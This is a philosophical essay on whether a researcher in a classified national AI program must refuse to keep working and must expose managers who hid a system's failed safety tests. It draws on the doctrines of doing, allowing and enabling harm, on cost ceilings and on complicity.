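# Personal Cost and the Duties to Refuse and to Expose: Researchers in National AI Programs

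## Refusing to take part and exposing wrongdoing: the two duties

A person who discovers that her employer is about to cause grave harm must decide whether she may go on working there and whether she must tell someone who could stop it. Moral philosophers usually treat these as separate questions, because the first is about her own actions and the second is about harm that others do. Many moral views also hold that a person must accept heavy losses rather than help cause grave harm, but only moderate losses to expose or stop harm that others cause. This difference matters a good deal for researchers in secret government work on artificial intelligence, who may lose their careers for refusing to take part and go to prison for disclosing what they know.

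A national AI program is a state-run or state-directed effort to build or deploy advanced AI. The state may employ the researchers or pay private companies to do the work, so someone with an ordinary job at a technology firm can be part of the program. Much of this work is classified, which means the government restricts the information to people with a security clearance and can prosecute those who share it without authorization. Secrecy adds far more to the risk of speaking out than to the risk of leaving, because a civilian can usually resign from a classified project without breaking the law but can seldom legally describe it to a journalist.

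The example throughout is Mara, an invented researcher in a classified national AI program. She has worked for some time on a system that the government intends to deploy. She learns that the system failed its safety tests and that the program's managers are hiding the results. If the government deploys the system as planned, it is likely to kill many people. Mara had no part in hiding the results. She must decide whether to keep working on the system and whether to tell anyone. In this example, she has read the results correctly, but real insiders often can't be certain that they have.

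### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, here not to contribute to grave harm. A positive duty is a duty to do something for others, here to expose or stop grave harm. Mara fulfils her negative duty by abstaining, which means not taking part in the harmful work, and her positive duty by exposing, which means giving information about the wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, observes that nobody disputes that people have duties not to harm others, but that whether duties to aid exist at all is controversial. Someone who criticizes Mara for staying silent therefore has more to prove than someone who criticizes her for continuing the work.

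Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* count against equating negative duties with inaction and positive duties with action. Philippa Foot's actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, so he does harm through inaction. Jonathan Bennett's benefactor telephones an attorney to cancel a regular payment and so lets a starving child die, which looks like allowing harm through an action. Philosophers still dispute such cases, but both kinds appear in Mara's situation. Resigning is a way of not contributing, though it takes a letter and perhaps an unpleasant meeting. And if it were Mara's job to enter failed tests in the safety file, leaving the entry blank would be part of the concealment, not merely silence about it.

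Mara will not deploy the system herself, but her research supplies the means that other people will use. She is therefore enabling harm, which is contributing by an action that lets another person complete the harm. On Foot's account, someone who starts or sustains the sequence of events that leads to a harm does harm, while someone who removes a barrier that would have halted the sequence only allows harm. Barry and Øverland reject this two-way division in *Responding to Global Poverty*. They argue that enabling harm is not morally equivalent to doing it but typically creates more stringent responsibilities than allowing it, and one of their examples is providing governments with the means to do harm. If Foot's treatment of enabling extended to research like Mara's, her continued work would look much more like a failure to prevent harm, and the contrast between her two duties would shrink.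 This report follows Barry and Øverland in treating enabling as covered by the negative duty.

### What an insider can do

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, describes a whistleblower as someone who discovers wrongdoing in her organization through her work and reports it to end a harmful policy. She can report inside the organization, to an outside supervisory authority, or to the public through the media. These three options and the ways of refusing give Mara seven acts to choose from.

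| Act | Does Mara stop contributing? | Who learns about the hidden tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a task | Only to that task | Nobody, though a supervisor learns that she refused |
| Transfer to other work | Yes, unless the new post also supports the system | Nobody |
| Resign silently | Yes | Nobody |
| Resign with a public statement | Yes | The public, but only if the statement contains the facts |
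| Report internally | No | Superiors or an internal oversight office |
| Report to an authorized outside body | No | Officials whom the law allows to receive the information |
| Publish secret material | No | Anyone, including hostile governments |

The right-hand columns show that a researcher can fulfill one duty without fulfilling the other. Mara could tell an oversight office about the tests and then go back to improving the system, which would expose the wrongdoing but not end her part in it. She could also resign without revealing the managers' secret. A public resignation may fulfill both duties, but in a classified program she can often lawfully say little more than that she left for reasons of conscience. That may prompt questions from a legislator or a journalist, but it does not give them the test results.

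The table lists acts from quiet to conspicuous, but the harm to the person who acts does not follow quite the same order. In a small team, declining a single task may damage a career more than a tactful resignation, and an internal report can bring retaliation that a departing employee escapes. Boot writes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even imprisonment. Public disclosure also raises the most ethical questions of the three ways of reporting. Many people regard whistleblowing as wrong in itself unless something justifies it, so a person who publishes secrets has to answer that charge as well as bear the penalty. Someone who merely leaves a job seldom faces that charge.

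### The cost ceiling

The cost ceiling is the greatest personal loss that a duty can require. Above it, the duty no longer binds. Barry and Øverland express the idea with a pair of terms. The *required cost* is the cost that a person has a responsibility to shoulder for some purpose, and the *necessary cost* is what she would in fact need to shoulder to achieve it. Writing *R* for the required cost, which is the ceiling, and *N* for the necessary cost, the rule is:

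*the duty binds if N ≤ R, and lapses if N > R.*

If *N* exceeds *R* and she pays it anyway, she has done more than her responsibilities required.

The duty to abstain and the duty to expose each have a limit on how much a person must lose to fulfill them. The asymmetry described at the outset is the claim that this limit is higher for abstaining. Its defenders usually appeal to each person's authority over her own body and life. If they are right, some losses would release Mara from the duty to expose the hidden tests but not from the duty to abstain.

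*N* is the personal cost of the least costly act that would achieve the purpose. If a transfer would end Mara's contribution, she cannot use the cost of resigning as an excuse to keep contributing. If the oversight office would stop the deployment, the prison sentence for publishing secrets has no bearing on whether she must go to that office. Cost becomes a serious objection when the less costly options do not work. Mara also does not have to bear costs all the way up to the ceiling. Barry and Øverland note that the required cost may be high while the cost a person should actually take on is much lower, because her efforts would probably fail or backfire. If nobody would act on a disclosure, for example, its futility limits Mara's duty, however much she could bear to lose.

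A high limit on the sacrifice that the duty to abstain can require does not make abstaining easy. Lichtenberg suggests that strict negative duties appeal partly because they seem easy to keep: one simply does not kill, attack or rob anybody. She argues that this impression is out of date, since ordinary shopping and travel now contribute to distant harms and are hard to give up. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the breadth of a moral demand, its reach into every part of life, from its depth, the size of the sacrifice. The consumer's difficulty is mostly breadth, while Mara's is depth, because the one thing she has to give up may be the profession she trained for.

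Philosophers disagree about how much positive duties can require a person to bear. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, argue that people do not in general have to bear more than moderate cost, even to save a child who is about to die in front of them. In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Fiona Woollard set the limit higher. She thought that a rescuer must wade into a pond for a drowning child even if doing so would almost certainly leave her with broken legs, though she need not give up her life or accept permanent, severe incapacity. Woollard was also inclined to think that the rescuer need not break her *own* legs to save the child. On her view, it matters whether the rescuer helps by giving something up or loses it as a side effect of helping. Retaliation against a whistleblower looks like a side effect, because Mara would hand over only information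 and other people would then impose the loss. If Woollard is right, Mara can be required to bear more than she could if speaking out were itself the sacrifice. Barry and Øverland concede elsewhere that there is little agreement on how much an innocent bystander must bear.

A ceiling also leaves out part of what makes a responsibility stringent. In Barry and Øverland's usage, a stringent responsibility constrains a person, in that she cannot justify refusing by pointing to the cost, and is also demanding, in that if she fails she must take on cost to put things right. In their example, someone who breaks an innocent person's limb must ordinarily bear a great deal to repair or compensate for the harm, whereas someone who is rude to him need only apologize. This second aspect already matters in Mara's case. She has been working on the system, so her silence may be worse than a bystander's.

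### Three meanings of "the cost excuses her"

Suppose Mara would go to prison for exposing the tests, and she says nothing. A friend remarks that the threat of prison excuses her. The friend may mean that the duty has lapsed. In that case Mara is permitted to stay silent, and her silence needs no excuse because it is not wrong. John Rawls used this idea to define acts beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) quotes him as saying that such acts would normally be required "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself." Joseph Raz offered a related analysis, in which a person can have a conclusive reason to act and also a second-order permission to set that reason aside. Concern for her own goals in life can support such a permission.

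The friend may instead be offering an excuse, meaning that Mara's silence was wrong but she is not to blame for it, perhaps because fear of prison left her unable to think clearly. Or the friend may mean only that the fear reduces her blame, so people should judge her less harshly than a colleague who kept quiet for a promotion.

If Mara had a permission not to warn people, they have no complaint against her. If she had only an excuse, she still failed them, and she may owe them an explanation or some effort at repair. Barry and Øverland argue that people who fail in a duty to assist have much more stringent responsibilities afterwards. A lapsed duty cannot create those responsibilities, since nobody has failed in it. It is harder to say whether a blameless failure can create them.

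The same threat may affect the two duties differently. The threat of prison might make it permissible for Mara to stay silent. If she were threatened with prison for refusing to work, she would have at most an excuse, and the work would still be wrong. So someone can hold that some hardships release a person from the duty to expose wrongdoing but not from the duty to refuse to take part, without condemning every researcher who keeps working out of fear.

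Where silence is permissible, speaking out is supererogatory, meaning good to do but beyond what duty requires. J. O. Urmson opened the modern discussion in 1958 with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, gives a more exact test for when such an act is optional. The bare minimum is the least costly permissible act available, and an act goes beyond it if it is permissible and costs the agent more, or risks doing so. Benn counts effort, time, resources, social standing and physical integrity as costs. Because risk is enough, Mara's disclosure could be supererogatory even if nobody punished her. Whether an act exceeds duty also depends on the alternatives. If Mara may say nothing, an internal report already exceeds her duty. If she must at least report internally, that report becomes the minimum, and going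 to an outside body at greater risk both fulfils her duty and exceeds it, provided it is the better thing to do.

Some moral theories set no limit on how much a duty can require of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "anti-supererogationist" position on which every morally good act is obligatory. It notes that classical utilitarianism lends itself to this reading, because if the basic principle is to promote the overall good, people aren't exempt from the best act just because it is hard on them. Someone who holds this view may pity and forgive Mara, but won't accept that the prospect of prison made her silence right. Most people's intuitions conflict with this view, and the idea of a cost ceiling depends on those intuitions.

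### Costs to Mara and costs to others

A limit on personal loss requires a way to measure that loss. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, a paper on duties to assist, proposes comparing how the agent would fare if she helped and if she did not, counting gains as well as losses and weighting each by its likelihood. A ten per cent risk of prosecution would count for less than certain prosecution, and a job offer from a rival laboratory would offset some lost salary. The paper allows that nothing can offset some losses, and suggests the loss of basic civil rights or close family members as examples. A long prison sentence is plausibly another, however much admiration it brought the researcher.

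The same paper counts costs to the people the agent is trying to help. A clumsy rescuer who would concuss the drowning child has to weigh that injury too. In Mara's case, the equivalent would be a disclosure that led the managers to bring the deployment forward, before anyone could intervene. The paper leaves out costs to anyone else, on the ground that the duty to assist holds between a particular agent and a particular recipient, and only the recipient is wronged if the agent does not act.

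But disclosing state secrets can also do great harm to other people. Publication might expose a colleague to prosecution or show a hostile government how to build the system. These losses don't count toward Mara's cost ceiling, because they are not hers. Her own losses can make disclosure optional, but serious enough losses to third parties can make it wrong, even if she is willing to go to prison. Her family's losses count in both ways, because her children's hardship is a loss to her as well as to them. Mara can sometimes limit the harm to third parties by choosing a different act from the table, for instance by giving the test results to officials cleared to read them and withholding the system's design.

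## Why avoiding harm may require greater sacrifice than preventing it

Mara's two duties can have different limits on personal sacrifice only if doing harm is morally different from allowing it. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify. Blair (2015), in a review of Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains that a loss large enough to permit someone to let another person be harmed may not be large enough to permit him to do the same harm himself. For example, he may let a child drown if the rescue would kill him, but he may not push the child into the pond, even to save his own life.

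Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) describes two cases in which a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get free. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. In Push, the boulder blocks the only route to the hospital, and Bob clears the way by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think that Bob may refuse to use his car as a barrier but may not push the boulder, even though in both cases Victor dies if Bob saves himself.

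Write *R*(doing) for the greatest loss a person must accept rather than do a given harm, and *R*(allowing) for the greatest loss he must accept rather than allow it. The doctrine is then:

*R*(doing) > *R*(allowing), for the same harm.

Bob's death falls between the two ceilings, since it is more than he must accept to save Victor but less than would permit him to kill Victor. The doctrine does not set the height of either ceiling. On Woollard's version, neither the ban on doing harm nor the permission to allow it is absolute. She thinks, for example, that a car owner must drive a heart attack victim to hospital even if the trip would seriously damage the car.

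### Three defences of the doctrine

Foot's defence starts from her distinction between starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events and failing to stop one. Someone who starts a new sequence interferes with the victim, while someone who fails to stop a sequence withholds help. Rights against interference (negative rights) are generally stronger than rights to goods and services (positive rights). So interfering requires more justification than withholding help, and doing harm therefore requires more justification than allowing it.

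This argument depends heavily on the premise that negative rights are stronger, which Foot's critics need not grant. A case from Frances Kamm, another defender of the distinction, gives some reason to grant it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where five others are standing. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could choose either track, but she clearly must not turn the trolley. Many people do think she may turn it if that would kill one person and save five, so the constraint against killing can give way when enough other lives depend on it.

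Warren Quinn tried to explain why negative rights come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his central passage at length, and the reasoning in it runs as follows:

1. Something is morally a person's own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.
2. Suppose that killing were no harder to justify than letting die. Other people could then kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose.
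3. Where they could not kill him, the balance of gains and losses would already explain why. His refusal would add nothing.
4. His body would therefore not really be his, and would seem to belong "to the human community".
5. People's bodies are their own, so killing must be harder to justify than letting die.

Quinn's right against harm is a right not to be harmed without one's consent. If consent made no difference, the right would give people no say in what is done to them, since harming a willing person would be just as wrong as harming an unwilling one. Morality also cannot give priority to every wish people have about their bodies, because these wishes can conflict, as when Susan wishes to marry Paul but he does not wish to marry her. Some wishes must take precedence, and Quinn argued that putting positive rights ahead of negative ones would be incoherent.

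Quinn wrote about gains to other people, but his argument extends to the agent's own losses. Suppose Mara were permitted to help kill people to save her career whenever she was permitted to let them die to save it. Those people would have no more moral protection against her work than against a stranger's failure to warn them, and their refusal to die for her career would add nothing to the moral weight of their loss.

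Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that some rights must take precedence, not that these must be negative rights. One could equally give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body, or to children's rights over adults' rights. Those rules would be arbitrary, but she thought their rationale was no worse than his. She called his argument "a funny sort of defense of negative rights" because it didn't identify anything about negative rights that made them specially worth respecting.

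Woollard accepts that there is a gap and fills it with the idea of imposition, which occurs when one person's behavior or needs intrude on what belongs to another. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on him *causally*, because a chain of events runs from her behavior to his body. If morality required a driver to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian whom something else was about to kill, the pedestrian's need would impose on her *normatively*, because she would have to use her body and her car for his benefit.

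Woollard's next premise is that a thing belongs to someone only if that person is protected from two kinds of imposition. Bob's car is not really his if others may take it whenever they need it, or if he must lend it out whenever lending would do more good. A ban on doing harm protects people from the first kind, causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm when preventing it would require a substantial sacrifice protects them from the second, normative imposition. Together the ban and the permission make up the doctrine of doing and allowing. Since a person's body belongs to her, Woollard concludes that some version of the doctrine must be true. This meets Howard-Snyder's objection, because a rule that favored the upper half of the body would leave people open to intrusion on the lower half.

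On Woollard's account, a duty to abstain does not impose on Mara in the normative sense, however much she loses by keeping it. It does not require her to use her body or skills for anyone, and she could fulfill it by staying at home. A duty to expose the tests does require her to use them for the sake of the people at risk. Her career would be just as ruined in either case, but this difference is a principled reason for treating that loss differently under the two duties.

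Two parts of Woollard's defence are open to challenge. A critic can say that people have some looser relation to their bodies that is neutral between doing and allowing. Woollard replies that such a relation would not properly recognize what a person's body is to her, but someone who thinks morality consists in producing the best outcome may accept that. The other part is her test for which facts belong to a harmful chain of events. In her book, an absence can be part of the chain if it is contrary to what people normally expect, which is how she explains Foot's absent actor. Blair imagines a war zone where bombs that suck the oxygen out of the air have become routine. The absence of oxygen would no longer be unexpected there, so on Woollard's account a bomber would seem merely to allow people to suffocate. The same difficulty could arise in a secretive program. If staff there routinely left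 failed tests out of the safety file, Mara's blank entry would begin to look like a mere omission.

### Attacks on the doctrine

The best-known attack on the moral distinction between killing and letting die is a pair of cases James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to the bathroom intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that other factors explain why typical killings are worse.

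Kamm disputed the verdict by asking what may be done to each man afterwards. She claimed that if the only way to bring the boy back to life were to kill the person responsible, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones, which suggests that people do see a difference between them. Scott Hill argued instead that Rachels had not matched the cases, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not have merely let the boy die. Hill thought that a third man who found his cousin drowning and chose to kill him rather than let him drown would behave worse than either of them.

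Quinn argued more generally that a right's strength depends on how much it takes to justify overriding it, and that an unjustified violation of a weaker right can be just as bad as one of a stronger right. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Rachels's cases are therefore a poor test of how much sacrifice each duty can require. Lifting a child out of a bathtub requires almost no sacrifice, so Jones was far below any plausible limit for rescue, just as Smith was far below any limit for refraining from murder. Both men could be equally wicked even if the two limits were very different. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, adds that the malice in the case seems to obscure every other factor.

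Shelly Kagan objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. Rachels's inference works only if a feature that matters anywhere makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traced this requirement to what he called the Additive Assumption, the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. But features might combine in other ways. If they multiplied, for example, doubling one would change nothing when another was zero. A defender of the doctrine can also produce a different matched pair, such as Woollard's snakebite cases, in which killing seems much worse. If one pair could prove a general claim, these two pairs would prove contradictory claims.

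Kagan nevertheless rejected the doctrine. He argued that nobody has distinguished doing from allowing in a way that both fits people's judgments and matters morally. One proposal is that a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened had he never existed. But a king might refuse food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him. The test could instead be whether the harm would have happened had the person reacted differently. Then someone who watches Maude drown also counts as killing her, since a different reaction would have saved her, and the distinction disappears. These examples refute tests that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They are weaker objections to the accounts of Foot and Woollard, which depend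 on whether a person's behavior is part of the sequence that leads to the harm.

Bennett's criticism most directly threatens the idea that Mara must bear more to abstain than to speak out. On his analysis, a person brings about a harm positively if most of the other ways he could have behaved at the time would not have led to it. Someone who pours salt on a slug positively brings about its death, because almost anything else he might have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car does not, because almost anything he might have done would have left it there. The number of alternatives seems morally unimportant, so Bennett concluded that the distinction is too. He suggested that people think killing is worse than allowing a death because killings are usually easier to avoid. On his view, neither is worse if they are equally difficult to avoid and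 nothing else differs.

In terms of cost ceilings, Bennett claims that the necessary cost *N* usually differs between the two kinds of case, while the required cost *R* does not. This could explain some of the criticism of staff who stay in harmful programs, since resigning usually costs less than leaking secrets. But it does not explain the snakebite cases, where *N* is Bob's life both times and most people still judge the cases differently. His analysis also has trouble with other cases. In one from Quinn, any movement by Henry would set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most of Henry's options would kill Bill, so by Bennett's test Henry would merely allow the death if he waved his arm, which seems plainly wrong.

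A defender of Bennett could reply that people have carried over a habit from ordinary cases to strange ones. Judgments about invented cases can be unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the choice was between a treatment that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Some critics suspect that the doctrine of doing and allowing appeals to people for the same reason, which is that they mind losses more than missed gains. Kamm answered with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to get protection from a coming plague of snakes and can arrive in time only by running over a sixth. All six stand to lose their lives, and it still seems wrong to run over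 the sixth.

Supporting the asymmetry by pointing out how demanding rescue would be without a limit also faces an objection from the philosopher David Sobel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* summarizes. Sobel held that this complaint counts what the rescuer would lose if she had to help but ignores what the victims would lose if she didn't have to. The complaint makes sense only if the losses a rule actively causes matter more than the losses it merely allows, which is the point in dispute. If Sobel is right, the moderate limit on rescue is not independent evidence for the doctrine, though the doctrine may still be true for the reasons Quinn and Woollard gave.

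### Enabling harm as a third category

Mara's research is hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm. Barry and Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, and they use two features to tell the three apart. There is *relevant action* when the explanation of how a person was connected to the harm refers to something she did. There is a *complete causal process* when an unbroken sequence links her action to the harm. Doing harm involves both features, enabling harm involves only relevant action, and allowing harm involves neither. Someone who pushes a cart down a hill into another person does harm. Someone who removes a rock that would have stopped a rolling cart enables harm, and someone who never puts a rock in the cart's way allows harm.

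Their ordering of ceilings, as Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, reports it, is:

*R*(doing) > *R*(enabling) > *R*(allowing).

Enabling ranks above allowing because an enabler "gives rise to cost". Barry explains that victims can tell someone who did or enabled the harm, but not a bystander, that they would be fine if she had not been around. Enabling ranks below doing because, in Barry and Øverland's view, people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost. That reason is weaker for some enablers than for others. A researcher who knows what her employer plans to do with her work has a good deal of control, and it is not obvious that her ceiling should be much lower than that of someone who does harm.

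Woollard objects that this category does not account for who has a claim to the barrier. Suppose Bob, bitten by the snake, can reach the hospital only in a car that is shielding Victor from the boulder. She thinks that Bob may take the car if he owns it but not if Victor does, and that taking Victor's car would count as doing harm. Barry answers that Bob enables harm in both cases, but that taking Victor's car also violates Victor's property rights. Both therefore agree that removing a protection is harder to justify when the victims have a claim to it. If the public has a claim to honest safety tests, helping to disable those tests would be harder to justify than withdrawing a safeguard one had provided as a favor.

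They also disagree about how high the enabling ceiling is. Barry and Øverland say a person clearly may not save his own limb from one runaway cart by removing a rock if this clears the way for another cart to kill an innocent person. Woollard does not find this clear. Most people would rather lose a job than a limb, so if Barry and Øverland are right, Mara may not go on enabling even one death just to keep her job. If Woollard's doubts are justified, it may be permissible to enable a death to avoid some severe losses.

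### Three experiments with carts and rocks

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether people without philosophical training recognize this third category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 users in the United States of Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom of a hill. Another man, John, pushes the cart, fails to block it with a rock, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way. In half the stories, John knows what will happen and could avoid contributing, or could help, with little sacrifice. In the other half, he does not know and could not be expected to.

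In the first experiment, participants had to call the case either "doing harm" or "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Called it allowing (first experiment) | Called it enabling (second experiment) | Mean agreement that he should compensate (third experiment) |
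|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart, knowingly | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart, unknowingly | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Fails to block the cart, knowingly | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Fails to block the cart, unknowingly | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, knowingly | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape, unknowingly | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock, knowingly | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, unknowingly | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

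The first experiment supports the view that barrier cases are hard to fit into two categories. Participants called them "allowing" more often than when John pushed the cart, but less often than when he failed to block it. When "enabling" was available, it became the most common answer in all four barrier cases, though where John knowingly removed the rock, it led by only one response and answers split almost evenly among the three labels. More than half of those who read that John pushed the cart *unknowingly* also called it enabling, although philosophers treat pushing as a clear case of doing. So people seem to use the word partly as a milder description of what a blameless person did.

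The compensation ratings depended heavily on what John knew. Participants treated enabling much like doing when he acted knowingly, and like allowing when he acted unknowingly. Enabling did not have a distinct level between the other two in either condition, so these results do not confirm the three-step ordering of ceilings. The third experiment measured what John owed after the injury, not how much he should have been willing to lose to avoid it. In every story where he acted knowingly, doing the right thing would have required little sacrifice. If the findings carry over to Mara, who knows what the system is likely to do, they suggest that ordinary people would expect her to make amends almost as if she had done the harm herself.

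### Why most researchers enable harm

In the cart stories, no one else acts after John does, but a researcher's work usually harms people only after several others have acted. Mara improves the system, managers approve it, officials decide to use it and operators switch it on. Her work is clearly a relevant action, but because of the later decisions, there is no complete causal process from her work to a victim. Woollard similarly observes that, in ordinary speech, people do not typically say that someone did a harm if it came about wholly through another person's independent will.

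Barry's example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which then uses them to terrorize its population. The seller enables the terror by knowingly supplying the means, which Barry calls a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm. Training a model for a dangerous use fits this description well. Other employees enable harm by removing a barrier, for instance by signing a misleading safety certificate or switching off a monitoring tool. To justify this, they must face a larger personal loss than would justify a bystander's silence, though perhaps a smaller one than would justify doing the harm themselves. A separate complication is that a colleague would have done the same work.

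Some staff do harm directly. A researcher who operates a system and aims it at a target is much like someone who fires a gun. Autonomous systems are harder to classify because, once a researcher releases one, it may cause harm without any further human decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woollard's view that, for people who design and use machines, the line between doing and allowing harm depends partly on norms that societies have yet to establish.

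### Fixed and rising ceilings

Most of these examples concern one death, while a deployed AI system could kill thousands. On one view, the most a person can be required to sacrifice keeps rising with the harm, so a person must give up more to save a thousand people than to save one. On another view, it rises only to a fixed limit. Nobody has to lose a leg to save a stranger's toe, and saving a stranger's life can require a larger sacrifice, but once the limit is reached, further lives don't increase what a person must give up.

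Barry and Øverland place a moderate limit on the duty to rescue, based partly on examples about people's savings. In one, Bob could divert an avalanche away from a child, but it would then destroy the new house in which he has invested most of his savings. Barry maintains that Bob may refuse if he knows that nobody will compensate him. He gives a different verdict on Peter Unger's example of a man who has put his retirement savings into a rare sports car and can save a child only by letting a trolley destroy it. Barry holds that this man must give up the car because he exposed his savings to undue risk. A child's life is at stake in both examples, so the limit depends on more than the size of the harm. However, each example involves only one child, and showing that the limit would stay the same for a thousand requires a further argument.

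Quinn and Woollard supply part of such an argument. If the most that rescue could require of Mara rose without limit as more strangers were endangered, then at some number her body and the rest of her life would be at their disposal. Woollard holds that people would have little real authority over their bodies if they lost it whenever something important was at stake. But she also allows strong considerations to override that authority, and thousands of deaths are a strong consideration. It is hard to believe that a loss just large enough to excuse silence about one death would also excuse silence about the destruction of a city.

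The choice between these views determines whether Mara's two duties still differ when the harm is very large. Suppose that exposing the tests would mean ten years in prison, and that the fixed limit on the duty to expose is the loss of a career. On the fixed view, she may stay silent whether the system would kill one person or a million, though she must still stop working on it even at a cost that would excuse her silence. On the rising view, prison might release her from speaking out about one death but not about a million. If the limits on both duties keep rising with the harm, both will eventually exceed the worst loss a person can suffer. No personal cost could then release her from either duty, so the asymmetry would hold for smaller harms but not for catastrophes.

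On the rising view, a duty requires more sacrifice when more lives are at stake. This affects the duties not to enable or allow harm more than the duty not to *do* harm, which already forbids Bob to kill one person even to save his own life. On this view, Mara can't tell whether the threat of prison releases her from the duty to speak until she has some idea of how many people would die. In a classified program, a single researcher may see too little of the plan to make that estimate.

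## Small and replaceable contributions

Mara might accept that enabling harm is worse than allowing it and still deny that she has to give up her career. She is one of several hundred people working on the system, and if she resigned, the program would hire someone else. This defence combines two claims: that her contribution is small, and that she is replaceable, meaning someone else would do the same work if she refused. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A contribution can be small but hard to replace, as when one missing signature holds up a launch, or large but replaceable, as when a chief scientist has a deputy who could take over the whole job.

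### Franz and Sassan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases, devised by Howard-Snyder, in which someone does a terrible thing that would have happened anyway. In one, Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the same prisoner in the same way at the same time. Franz plainly killed the man, so this case, like Kagan's case of the king, is a counterexample to tests based on what would have happened without the agent. Howard-Snyder added that Hans's readiness to take over "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

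Sassan, an assassin, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and knows he could shoot Baxter instead, but he wants Victor dead and fires. Almost anything else Sassan might have done would also have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's analysis he does not positively bring it about. Bennett replied that Sassan did at least make Victor die at that moment, since Baxter would have fired a little later. Howard-Snyder answered by moving Baxter closer to Victor, or giving him a faster gun, so that Victor would die at the same instant either way.

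She had to adjust the story that far to make Baxter a perfect substitute, and few employees have one. Whoever replaces Mara will need a security clearance and time to learn the code, and in the meantime someone may discover the hidden tests. Even when someone else would do the work, they would often do it later or less well.

Sassan could also stop his own substitute, an option Howard-Snyder does not give Franz. Mara may be in a similar position, so she isn't necessarily powerless even if she is replaceable. Her resignation might change nothing, but a report to an oversight office might stop her successor as well.

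Howard-Snyder mentions no penalty for refusing, so neither case settles how much a person must sacrifice to avoid taking part. Like Rachels's bathtub cases, both concern conduct with no reason in its favor, so Quinn's reply to Rachels applies here too. Even if Hans's presence makes Franz's actual conduct no less wicked, it may reduce the loss that Franz would have been obliged to accept rather than torture the prisoner.

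Suppose the Gestapo would have shot Franz for refusing. If nobody else would have tortured the prisoner, Franz would not have been justified in doing it to save his own life. But if Hans would have done it in his place, Franz would have died for refusing and the prisoner would have been no better off. Some people will think this changes what morality can require of Franz, and others will think that nobody may torture a man to death even in these circumstances.

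### Complicity without making a difference

Christopher Kutz developed his theory of complicity partly from the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that no single one affected how many people died. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a post on Peter Levine's website, quotes his principle that a person who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make." The principle depends on a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Mara means her work to be part of building the system, but she does not mean it to help hide the tests, so Kutz's principle ties her more closely to the deployment than to the cover-up.

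*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2010) treats a participatory intention as a "threshold condition" of accountability, which determines whether a person has to answer for the outcome at all, but not what she then owes. Levine's post suggests that the airmen owed regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman would be morally defective if he did not care what happened because he had no effect on the number killed. But these obligations are responses to something already done, and they do not settle how severe a punishment an airman should have risked rather than fly.

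*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* gives a different account, in which some complicity comes from a person's professional role, when that role depends on the principles of the organization around it. If Mara's program makes it a policy to conceal failed tests, a safety officer who does his job as the program defines it takes part in the wrong, even if his signature changes nothing.

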